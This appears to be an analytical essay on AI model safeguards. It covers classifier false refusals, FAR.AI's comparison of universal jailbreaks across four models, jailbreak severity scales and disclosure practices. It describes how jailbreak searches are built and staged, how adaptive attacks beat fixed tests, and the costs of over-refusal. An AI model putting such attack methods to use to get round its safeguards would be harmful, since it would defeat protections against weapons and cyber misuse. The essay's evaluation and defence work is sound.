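Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no rate. Its announcement describes no outside attempt to bypass the classifier. The outside experts commented on the rules, which can help Anthropic decide what to block, but only attacks on the classifier can show how hard it is to bypass.

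The revision shrank the safety margin, so an attack test is important. A small bypass that would once have produced only a harmless answer about a blood test might now produce something useful to an attacker. A better classifier could make up for this, and Anthropic says the new one distinguishes harmless from dual-use questions more finely. Fable 5 also launched with the company's older weapons classifiers, which would provide a second barrier if they are still running. The most direct check would be to have the same red-teamers attack the old and new classifiers and compare how long each took to bypass.

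### Ten harmful exchanges in ten million

Even a very accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a model handles 10 million exchanges, 10 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. It would stop about 10 harmful exchanges and 5,000 harmless ones.

A 99% catch rate is realistic when nobody is trying to evade the classifier. On ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, Fable 5's cyber classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. A skilled attacker could make the rate much lower, and the 5,000 false refusals would remain.

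The chance that a blocked exchange is really harmful is:

P(harmful | blocked) = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Here b is the share of exchanges that are harmful, r is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless exchanges that it blocks. With the invented numbers, the chance that a blocked exchange is harmful is about 0.2%, or one in 500. To make half of all blocks correct, the developer would have to reduce false refusals from one in 2,000 harmless exchanges to about one in a million.

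These odds also affect account bans. A single block is almost no evidence that a user is dangerous, so a developer has to look for repeated ones. Two blocks in two exchanges would raise the chance that a user was harmful to about 80% if false refusals occurred at random, but a virologist's questions trigger the classifier repeatedly for the same reason. Repeated blocks may therefore mostly identify legitimate specialists, whom human reviewers have to distinguish from attackers who have learned to sound like them.

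### The price of earlier access

Anthropic's defence is that the alternative was to hold the model back. It says a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research and labs, made the same argument to Fortune (2026) at launch, conceding that the classifiers might block some benign requests at first. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* strongly criticised the hidden limits but accepted the visible classifiers. It described them as frustrating, but said Anthropic was within its rights and "intellectually consistent" in using them.

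This is a good argument, and it holds up fairly well even for the biologists. If Anthropic had delayed Fable 5, everyone else would have waited longer for a better model, and the biologists would have gone on using Opus 4.8, the model their blocked questions went to anyway. The biologists lost some time to interruptions, and in some cases money, but they didn't lose access to anything they had before.

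The argument weakens the longer the blocking lasts. A delay of weeks or months is reasonable in exchange for early access, but professional biologists were still waiting in the autumn. Fable 5.1 then launched with a wider cyber margin. If each new model is more dangerous than the last and launches before its classifiers are precise, people working in restricted fields will always be waiting for the next revision.

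How much blocking hurts legitimate users also depends on what the system does after it blocks a request. If it refuses outright, as it does by default for developers using the API, the blocked user gets less than they would have if the launch had been delayed.

### Do false refusals belong in a safety case?

In the narrow sense, the costs to legitimate users don't belong in a safety case. Clymer and colleagues' top claim is that the model keeps the risk of large-scale harm below a threshold, and blocking a question about a blood test does not raise that risk. There is also a good reason to leave convenience out of the calculation. A developer that could weigh customer satisfaction against expected deaths would be tempted to do so whenever the safety evidence was poor.

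But false refusals can weaken the other claims in the safety case, including the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. Anthropic had promised from the start to change its biology classifier, and it did so two months after launch because the classifier was blocking too much. Anthropic retrained it, but a company under more commercial pressure might raise the threshold for blocking instead. Either way, red-teaming results for the launch classifier no longer describe the one in use.

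Another claim is that evading the safeguards takes more effort than attackers will make. In 2025, Anthropic argued that few people had a reason to look for jailbreaks because its classifiers blocked so little legitimate work. That argument applied much less to Fable 5, because its classifiers blocked legitimate work by biologists and penetration testers, who then had a reason to look for jailbreaks. Strict classifiers also increase demand for exemptions, which carry their own risks.

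Blocking can also drive users away. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. When a biologist switches to a less protected model, the harm is indirect: revenue moves to a developer with weaker safeguards, though the switch doesn't make the biologist a threat. People who defend networks may also end up with worse tools. A safety case for a single model would leave out both effects, and nobody has measured how large they are.

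A sensible compromise is to keep the limit on harm unchanged and make the safety evidence conditional on the false refusal rate. The developer would report how often the exact classifiers it tested block harmless requests, separately for groups such as biologists and security professionals, and explain why it expects to keep them at that setting. Anthropic's 2025 prototype, which refused 44% of ordinary traffic, would fail this condition. The launch version of Fable 5's biology classifier would have met it only temporarily, because Anthropic already intended to replace it.

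## FAR.AI's comparison of four models' safeguards

Developers and AISI have mostly tested one company's safeguards at a time, with different questions, access and pass marks, so their results don't show whose safeguards are stronger. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini and none for Fable 5 or Sol.

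### The same 1,500 attacks

FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, starts from 67 jailbreak techniques. FAR.AI adapted most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums, and developed a few itself. The 67 techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. FAR.AI drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work in practice. FAR.AI fixed all the attacks in advance, so none changed in response to a model's refusals.

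The attacks used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests asked for specific technical details without giving a purpose, and the other half made a harmful purpose clear. Language models wrote most of the requests, and outside specialists reviewed the technical half.

Sending every request with every attack would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested in three rounds. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it for that domain if it worked on fewer than four. It tried the remaining attacks on 24 other requests, again requiring half to succeed, and then on all 72. To pass the final round, an attack had to work on at least three-quarters of a domain's requests. An attack with a true success rate of three-quarters would pass the first round about 97% of the time, so that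 round should have discarded few effective attacks.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 448 | 249 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

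On Grok, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal in at least one domain, so someone with the red-teamer's knowledge would need only one or two tries to find one. The red-teamer's experience mostly helped exploit weaknesses that random search had also found. The two methods gave closely matching results on which of the five domains Grok and Gemini were weakest in.

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had retrained its cyber classifier to end the June suspension. The result is therefore some outside evidence for the restored system, although it doesn't measure how well the classifier stops Amazon's technique. The test also came before the August revision that made the biology classifier much less strict.

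### Biology held on all four models

FAR.AI's cost tables record no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, while Grok and Gemini had them in every other domain. FAR.AI also tested harmful requests without any jailbreak, and the results suggest that runtime classifiers are part of the reason. The next table shows how often each company's systems blocked these requests before the model began to answer, averaged over the two kinds of request.

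| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 100% | 90% |
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 100% | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 100% | 88% |

Google and SpaceXAI blocked most requests at this stage only in biology, which is also the only domain where their models held up. But early blocking can't fully explain the results, because Sol held up in chemistry even though OpenAI blocked almost none of the plain chemical requests before the model answered. Sol's resistance there must have come from its own training or from monitors that act later.

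Grading errors may also explain part of the good result in biology. Automated graders decided whether each answer was helpful, relevant and sufficiently detailed. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the graders had missed 24% of the real successes overall and 33% of those in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would be credited with about 48 successes, fewer than the 54 it needed to count as universal. The miss rate is probably lower for the strongest attacks, because FAR.AI recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of recorded universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence for Grok's and Gemini's safeguards than it appears.

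The grading is a smaller concern for the two models whose safeguards held throughout the comparison. FAR.AI's staff also read 100 answers from each of those models' predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second look found no real jailbreaks.

In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave gives mostly mundane reasons why biology is better defended: developers started there, their voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and good safeguards take about a year to develop. He adds that the line between harmless and dangerous questions is clearer in biology than in chemistry, where the sensitive knowledge is about manufacturing and much of it has ordinary uses.

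### What the dollar figures measure

FAR.AI calculated each headline cost by dividing what it spent on random search against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each implies a total spend of roughly $3,700.

An average like this doesn't describe a real attacker very well. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and the 63 may include many versions of the same trick. *AI Security Leaderboard* therefore makes a second estimate for an attacker who takes combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that proves reliable. In simplified notation, the expected cost is:

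cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (1/u) × d

Here c is the price of one query, s is the share of combinations that pass the quick screen, and u is the share that pass both tests. The factor d is 1 when the successful combinations are all different and rises as they become near-duplicates, because a model with one weakness takes longer to break than a model with ten separate weaknesses.

Suppose a query costs 10 cents, 10% of combinations pass the screen, 2% pass both tests, and d, the correction for near-duplicates, is 1.2. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 queries per combination, costing $1.75, and has to try about 50 combinations. The total is $87.50, or $105 after multiplying by d.

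With FAR.AI's real data, this method gives a cost of $206 for a universal cyber jailbreak on Grok and $581 for one on Gemini. If the attacker skips the quick screen, the costs rise to $954 and about $6,200. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives Grok's cyber figure as $24, apparently from the simple average. Estimates for the same model and domain therefore differ by a factor of about 40, depending on the assumptions about the attacker's behavior. The models rank in the same order under every setting FAR.AI tried, so the figures are much more useful for comparing models than as estimates of what a jailbreak would actually cost.

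The launch post also says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain. The technical report supports a narrower claim, because it requires the $58 jailbreak to work reliably in only one of the five domains, and no jailbreak counted as universal for biology.

### Why "none found" gives a lower bound

The formula gives an infinite cost for Fable 5 and Sol because u is zero. FAR.AI instead calculates a 95% bound, using the same reasoning as the 3/H bound for hours of red-teaming. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the share that would work is probably no higher than 3 in 1,000. FAR.AI converts that kind of limit into a cost of at least $14,200.

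If three in 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations were universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, there would be some 300,000 of them, and random search would still have had a 5% chance of missing them all. There may also be none. Both models receive the same figure in every domain, so the comparison can't show which is better defended.

The bound also applies only to someone who searches FAR.AI's collection at random. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in the same test, although AISI had found one before launch in six hours of expert work. At $520 an hour, the rate Anthropic calculated for its top bounty, six hours would cost about $3,100. OpenAI changed the safeguards after AISI's test, so that jailbreak may no longer work. But the example shows how an expert with a different method could spend much less than $14,200.

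### How Sol could hold here and fall to AISI

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol within days of its release, and the model resisted all 1,500 attacks. AISI's experts, however, had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of their own testing. OpenAI's work to block those jailbreaks before launch may explain part of the difference. AISI also tested long tasks, while FAR.AI used ordinary chat requests with at most a few scripted follow-up messages.

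The main difference is probably that AISI's experts could change their approach as they learned how the safeguards worked. FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses, because running them for every request on every model would have been far too expensive. It acknowledges that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended systems.

A fixed test is fair to every developer and easy to repeat. It shows whether a company has dealt with widely known attacks, but not how long its defences would last against someone who studies them. Davies says attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve, so a test with a fixed list of attacks also becomes easier to pass over time.

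Fixed and adaptive attacks can rank models differently. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 models. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% of the time when attackers could adapt over a conversation. For Anthropic's models, the success rate rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did fairly poorly on single prompts but had the lowest rate in conversations, about 8%. Cisco didn't test for universal jailbreaks, so its percentages aren't comparable with FAR.AI's, but they are a good reason not to treat a ranking from fixed attacks as final.

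Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break Anthropic's or OpenAI's best systems. Two 40-hour weeks at $520 an hour would cost about $42,000, which is consistent with FAR.AI's lower bound. AISI's experts often needed only hours, but they had help that ordinary attackers lack. A safety case needs this kind of estimate for adaptive attackers without special access, and the leaderboard doesn't provide one.

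Gleave doubted for a decade that anyone could make AI models robust. He now thinks defenders have the advantage when an attacker needs detailed help over many messages, because the attacker has to get thousands of words out of the model without triggering any monitor. He is more pessimistic about requests that have both harmless and harmful uses, which are most common in cybersecurity.

### The Minimal Standard

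Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks can reliably extract usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that several developers already use and have described publicly, so companies don't have to invent new defences to meet it.

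A model that fails FAR.AI's test has a weakness that attackers could find with public techniques and that its developer could have fixed. This is strong evidence against any safety case that relies on the model's safeguards in that domain. A model that passes has only met the minimum, and FAR.AI says it is not certifying such models as secure. A model could also pass despite an attack that worked on 70% of a domain's requests, or a narrow jailbreak that worked on a single important one.

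A failing result doesn't prove that the model gave an attacker real help, because FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were correct. Its specialists also disagreed somewhat about how harmful the chemical and explosives requests were. Neither problem is likely to change the result for a model with hundreds of universal jailbreaks, but both would matter if a model failed narrowly.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test more closely. The standard seems well suited to both uses, provided the attacks keep changing. Once developers know which techniques the test uses, they can train their classifiers on them, and a pass would then be weaker evidence that a model's safeguards can stop other attacks.

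The standard also has no limit on false refusals, so a company could pass by blocking every question about chemistry. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated it as a biology question and sent him to an older model. A fairer ranking would report false refusals next to the jailbreak counts.

### Do attackers move to the weakest model?

If attackers try another model after a refusal, as FAR.AI warns, the public's protection depends largely on whichever sufficiently capable model has the weakest safeguards.

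In the uplift model's worked example, novices who switched to an equally capable rival without effective safeguards would do as much harm as the same number of novices using a jailbreak of the guarded model. Total uplift would exceed the limit if more than one in six novices switched.

It is less clear how readily attackers switch assistants. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found evidence that members of the terrorist group Boko Haram had used six AI assistants, and The Cognitive Revolution mentions that the group trained its cells in jailbreaking. This makes switching plausible, but it doesn't show that refusals by one assistant drove them to another. Some attackers may give up, or attract attention while still trying.

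An attacker who switches to a less capable model also gets less useful help. FAR.AI measured safeguards, not abilities, so its results don't show how much of the help Fable 5 could give an attacker is also available from Grok. If Fable 5 is much better at finding unknown software flaws, its classifiers still restrict access to that extra ability, however weak Grok's safeguards are. For help that both models can give, adding basic classifiers to Grok would reduce total harm much more than strengthening Fable 5's.

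A developer can't prove its release is safe by pointing to the leaderboard or excuse weak safeguards by pointing to its rivals. SpaceXAI could hardly argue that others offer the same help with equally little protection, because the safeguards on two of the three other models held. But Anthropic could argue that a jailbreak of Fable 5 gives an attacker nothing new if Grok would have answered anyway. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes an industry rating scheme that uses this kind of comparison. The comparison is a sensible way to decide which repair is most urgent, but it has the odd effect that one company's poor safeguards make every other company's jailbreaks look less serious.

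The comparison did not include open-weight models, which have the weakest safeguards. FAR.AI also tests each leading open-weight model, and Gleave says it has never needed more than a few hours to break one's safeguards. He expects that if Google and SpaceXAI matched the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

### Replies and later rankings

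FAR.AI sent its full findings to the companies before publishing them. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, the lead author of the safety strategy discussed earlier, replied that the results were not "a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because jailbreaks differ in severity. The count doesn't measure severity, as he says, but an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works, so this is a weak defence of a model with 249 jailbreaks. Anthropic credited its result to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a journalist's request for comment.

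Gleave reports that developers react very differently when his organisation, FAR.AI, tells them about a serious universal jailbreak. One may treat it as its most urgent problem, while another says fixing it is "not on our roadmap". Disclosure can work, though. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that after FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would try to persuade people of extremist ideas, newer versions tried far less often.

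FAR.AI also tests safeguards for developers before release, as it did with ChatGPT agent. There is no sign that this work biased the comparison, in which every model faced the same attacks. But a developer that has worked with FAR.AI's red team may already have fixed the weaknesses the team knows how to find, and would then do better in the comparison than against unfamiliar attackers.

Other rankings partly agree with FAR.AI's. The security company F5 uses a different method, but in August its *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) also placed Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last. A later edition, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, places the newer Grok 4.7 third and Fable 5.1 seventh. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan's tracker found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure, which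 FAR.AI's fixed attacks would not reveal.

FAR.AI has promised to update its leaderboard with each major release and to add open-weight models. It has apparently not yet published results for Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, both released in September, so its figures are for models that their developers have already replaced.

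## How jailbreaks are graded and reported

Rohin Shah replied to FAR.AI that jailbreaks differ in severity. Any safety case that relies on classifiers therefore needs a standard for which jailbreaks would defeat it. Developers expect people to find jailbreaks after release, so finding one can't be enough by itself, but some jailbreaks must be enough, or no finding could ever count against the release. Unless a developer and its critics agree on the standard beforehand, they will have the same dispute over each new finding.

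In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how severe the bypass of Claude Fable 5 was. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists this unresolved question among the costs of having no established process. *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* (Gold, 2026) quotes the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman, who accepted that national security requires discretion but criticised "the absence of any meaningful process". Anthropic proposed a shared severity scale in July, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed another in November. Both scales cover only cyberattacks, not biological weapons, the danger for which Anthropic first built its classifiers.

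### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic wrote a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), it is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The CJS scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

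A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is how many targets or offensive tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and how little skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

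The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level, but if capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Without this rule, a widely known jailbreak that anyone can use would still get many points from the other axes, even if it only produced what a free tool already offers.

Anthropic lets graders raise the provisional level but not lower it. It gives three example reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough by itself, a fix is unlikely soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed ones. The first reason matters for a technique that reveals one unknown flaw in widely used software, because such a technique would get no points for breadth.

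A company can't lower a jailbreak's level after scoring it, but it can still choose low scores, and a zero for capability gain determines the level regardless of the other scores. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies it is used to judge will have a credibility problem, and suggests moving it to an independent security body such as OWASP.

The scale also differs from the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues, which estimates how many more novices would succeed. To get the top score of 4 for capability gain, a jailbreak has to produce expert-level work or significantly speed up experts, with severe consequences if misused. A technique that made a million novices moderately competent might score lower, even if it did more damage in total. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a jailbreak can still count as severe if it greatly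 reduces the expertise, time or resources a harmful task requires. But a developer can't convert a CJS level into expected harm, so the scale can show that a finding is serious but not whether it pushes risk over the developer's limit.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. In its example, someone jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to find the flaw, which no other tool or model could have found. The jailbreak scores high on capability gain because it would have given the attacker a way into a huge number of systems.

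Suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same output. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing. Because the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is graded CJS-0. The grade differs from the earlier case only because other tools now detect the vulnerability.

Mitchell reports two simpler examples from Anthropic's list. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a harmless database attack like those in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

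By this logic, a grader who looked only at the reported outputs would probably also rate Amazon's finding about Fable 5 as CJS-0, since Anthropic says weaker models can match those outputs. The technique itself might score higher on harder targets.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that the Forum had six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. His testimony appears in the Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. The six firms include all four companies that Anthropic named as drafters of its scale. Tom's Hardware found the Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test, was not listed as a member.

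The Forum's framework has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The four scores combine into a rating from low to critical. The next table compares the two schemes.

| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | The Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Top score for expert-level output, or a large benefit to experts, with severe consequences | Top score if the jailbroken model attacks about as well as it would with no safeguards |
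| Breadth or scope | Zero if the technique works on one vulnerability only | Zero for one fixed action or target; top score if it works unchanged for two unrelated kinds of cyber task |
| Ease of use | Higher when the user needs less skill with language models | Zero if an expert has to steer it; top score if a novice can start an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Zero if it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Zero if it takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure; top score if anyone can look it up |

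The Forum's top score for capability gain is easier to test than Anthropic's. A developer can run the same tasks on the jailbroken model and on a version without safeguards, then compare the results. OpenAI did much the same when it measured how well GPT-5.6 Sol performed under a jailbreak. But the comparison doesn't show how dangerous the model is without safeguards. Two models of very different ability could both get a 3 if both offered an attacker something new.

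The Forum also appears to have dropped a questionable feature of Anthropic's draft, under which a jailbreak can score zero for discoverability because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. If that reporter found it in an afternoon, someone else could too, even if the reporter tells no one. A developer could therefore make its testers' findings look less severe by binding them to secrecy. According to Tom's Hardware, the score in the Forum's version depends on the money, access and equipment a person needs to find the jailbreak.

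The Forum adds that ordinary policies and security practices can deal with a jailbreak graded zero, but that the grade doesn't mean the jailbreak is harmless or that the developer should ignore it. The Forum will take comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. Business Standard reports that the Forum also plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks.

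Neither scheme gives separate points for how long a jailbreak keeps working. The CNAS commentary, published a few days before Anthropic first outlined its scale, includes this as "depth", along with universality, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and how widely it could spread. Depth ranges from a single question and answer to a long task that the model carries out by itself. CNAS notes that AISI took hours to develop a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges and days to extend it to multi-step agentic work. OpenAI's argument for releasing Sol relied on the difficulty of keeping a jailbreak going for many turns, so depth may be the most important thing to grade for a safety case like that one.

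Resilient Cyber points out that the grading also omits what the jailbroken model can reach. The same technique is much more dangerous on a model that controls a company's servers than on a customer-service chatbot. CVSS scores similarly did not show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine was exposed, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped using them to decide how quickly federal agencies must fix flaws.

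### Measuring against tools that already exist

Both schemes grade a jailbreak by what it adds to the tools already available. That way, a jailbreak that yields a textbook exercise doesn't delay work on one that finds unknown flaws, and governments and journalists don't treat every bypass as an emergency.

A jailbreak's score can fall without anyone becoming safer. Log4Shell is a favourable example because defenders gained as much as attackers after 2021, when they got scanners that find the flaw and a patch that removes it. If several AI models learned to write the same new kind of attack code and defenders had no protection against it, the score for each jailbreak would fall just as far. But the danger would have risen, because attackers could get the code from more places.

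Suppose five companies' models can all write this code after a jailbreak. Each company could score its own jailbreak zero because the other four models offer the same help. If all five fixed their jailbreaks, attackers would lose that help altogether, but none of them would have a reason under the scale to go first.

A jailbreak's score can depend heavily on whether graders count a rival's model as an available tool when it helps only after a jailbreak. If they do, a jailbreak that worked on every model could score zero on all of them, which would be absurd. It makes more sense to count only what a rival's model provides with its safeguards working, but graders would then have to test those safeguards too, and safeguards change constantly.

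One existing scale works in the opposite direction. 0DIN runs a bug-bounty programme that, according to 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion*, scores hundreds of submissions a month. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* amounts to:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of vendors whose models the jailbreak works on, M the share of models, R the share of harmful subjects it can adapt to, and F the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with answers of 80% quality, scores 6.95. If it worked on all the vendors and models, it would score 8.4. The formula has no term for what an attacker could get elsewhere, so it would overrate a widespread but useless jailbreak. But it does give a higher score to a weakness the whole industry shares than to one company's mistake.

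Fixing the comparison date, as Anthropic did with its 2023 baseline for Claude Opus 4, would also keep dangers from disappearing from the ratings. But a scale tied to November 2021 would rate the discovery of Log4Shell as severe forever.

It would be better to report two grades for each jailbreak, one comparing it with today's tools and one comparing it with the tools available on a fixed date. The first shows which repair is most urgent, and the second shows how far AI has raised the danger overall. A developer that promises in its safety case to keep total harm below a limit needs the fixed-date grade, adjusted for whatever defenders have gained since then.

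### How findings reach developers

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also wanted a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks. A playbook can help only with jailbreaks that developers hear about. In an August 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper, who has found universal jailbreaks in several model families, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI argue that developers never hear about many jailbreaks.

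OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of weapons-related jailbreaks only from researchers who have joined a bounty programme and signed a confidentiality agreement. They grade each report by criteria the researcher can't see. Some bounties run for only a month or two. Researchers who aren't accepted or won't sign have no safe way to report a jailbreak directly to the company. Looking for jailbreaks also breaks the companies' usage rules, and the legal protections they offer to people who report ordinary security flaws may not apply.

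Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's agreement as barring disclosure of "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without consent. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, but neither agreement clearly allows the finder to warn the other companies.

Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it opened after the June suspension, is much more open than the weapons programme. Anyone can submit a jailbreak through HackerOne without signing a confidentiality agreement, though submissions are unpaid. Finders may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the programmes to outside pressure, since the government had just shut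 the model down over a cyber jailbreak. A more charitable explanation is that a published method for getting help with a biological weapon could do damage that no patch would undo, whereas publicity about a software flaw often helps defenders fix it.

Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and prefers that users report bad answers through its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could flag an answer but not describe the method that produced it, and nobody acknowledged their report. SpaceXAI directs jailbreak reports to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

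### The case for a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would accept reports of jailbreaks all year, check who sent them, and grade each jailbreak on one scale with help from outside specialists. It would notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the companies a limited period to fix the problem. It would then pay the finder from a fund the companies contribute to and help the finder publish. It would also publish statistics for each model on how many jailbreaks people had found, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

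One method for reporting flaws in AI systems comes from software security. The CERT Coordination Center, part of a software research institute, has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988, and no single company can bury a finding indefinitely. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. The tool still depends on AI developers choosing to respond.

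Developers have good reasons for some secrecy, since anyone can use a jailbreak that is published before the company fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and want the agreements to keep covering full prompts and harmful answers. They object to secrecy that continues after the fix and covers even the fact that a jailbreak existed. They suspect that companies want this additional secrecy to protect their reputations and limit their legal liability, because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue. That is plausible, but their evidence for the liability motive is mostly a warning from legal scholars and OpenAI's temporary support for a bill limiting such claims.

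Jailbreaks can also be harder to disclose safely than ordinary software flaws. A patch usually removes a software flaw, so publishing the details afterwards does limited harm, but a repaired classifier may still miss close variants of the jailbreak, as AISI expected with GPT-5.6 Sol. The clearing house would therefore have to keep many methods secret for longer than software researchers are used to. Criminals and governments would also want to steal its collection of working jailbreaks.

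Companies already exchange some of this information privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that its members have shared information of the kinds their agreement covers, which include jailbreaks. This may speed up repairs, but it doesn't help companies outside the Forum, and the public can't tell how often members share information.

These difficulties don't justify keeping the statistics secret. A company can report that it received 12 severe jailbreaks and fixed them in nine days on average, without telling attackers how any of them worked.

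### What stays unpublished

Secrecy also limits what we can learn from the tests that companies do publish. According to iAfrica, most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own testing. A company that runs several red-teaming campaigns can choose which to describe, and its testers may be unable to correct its account.

Suppose testers find a universal jailbreak once per 1,000 hours on average, and companies run 30 separate campaigns of 1,000 hours each. By chance, about 11 of them (37%) would find none. If the public saw only those 11, it would see accurate reports of 11,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. Readers who applied the 3/H rule would be confident that the rate was at most about one per 3,700 hours, when the true rate is nearly four times that.

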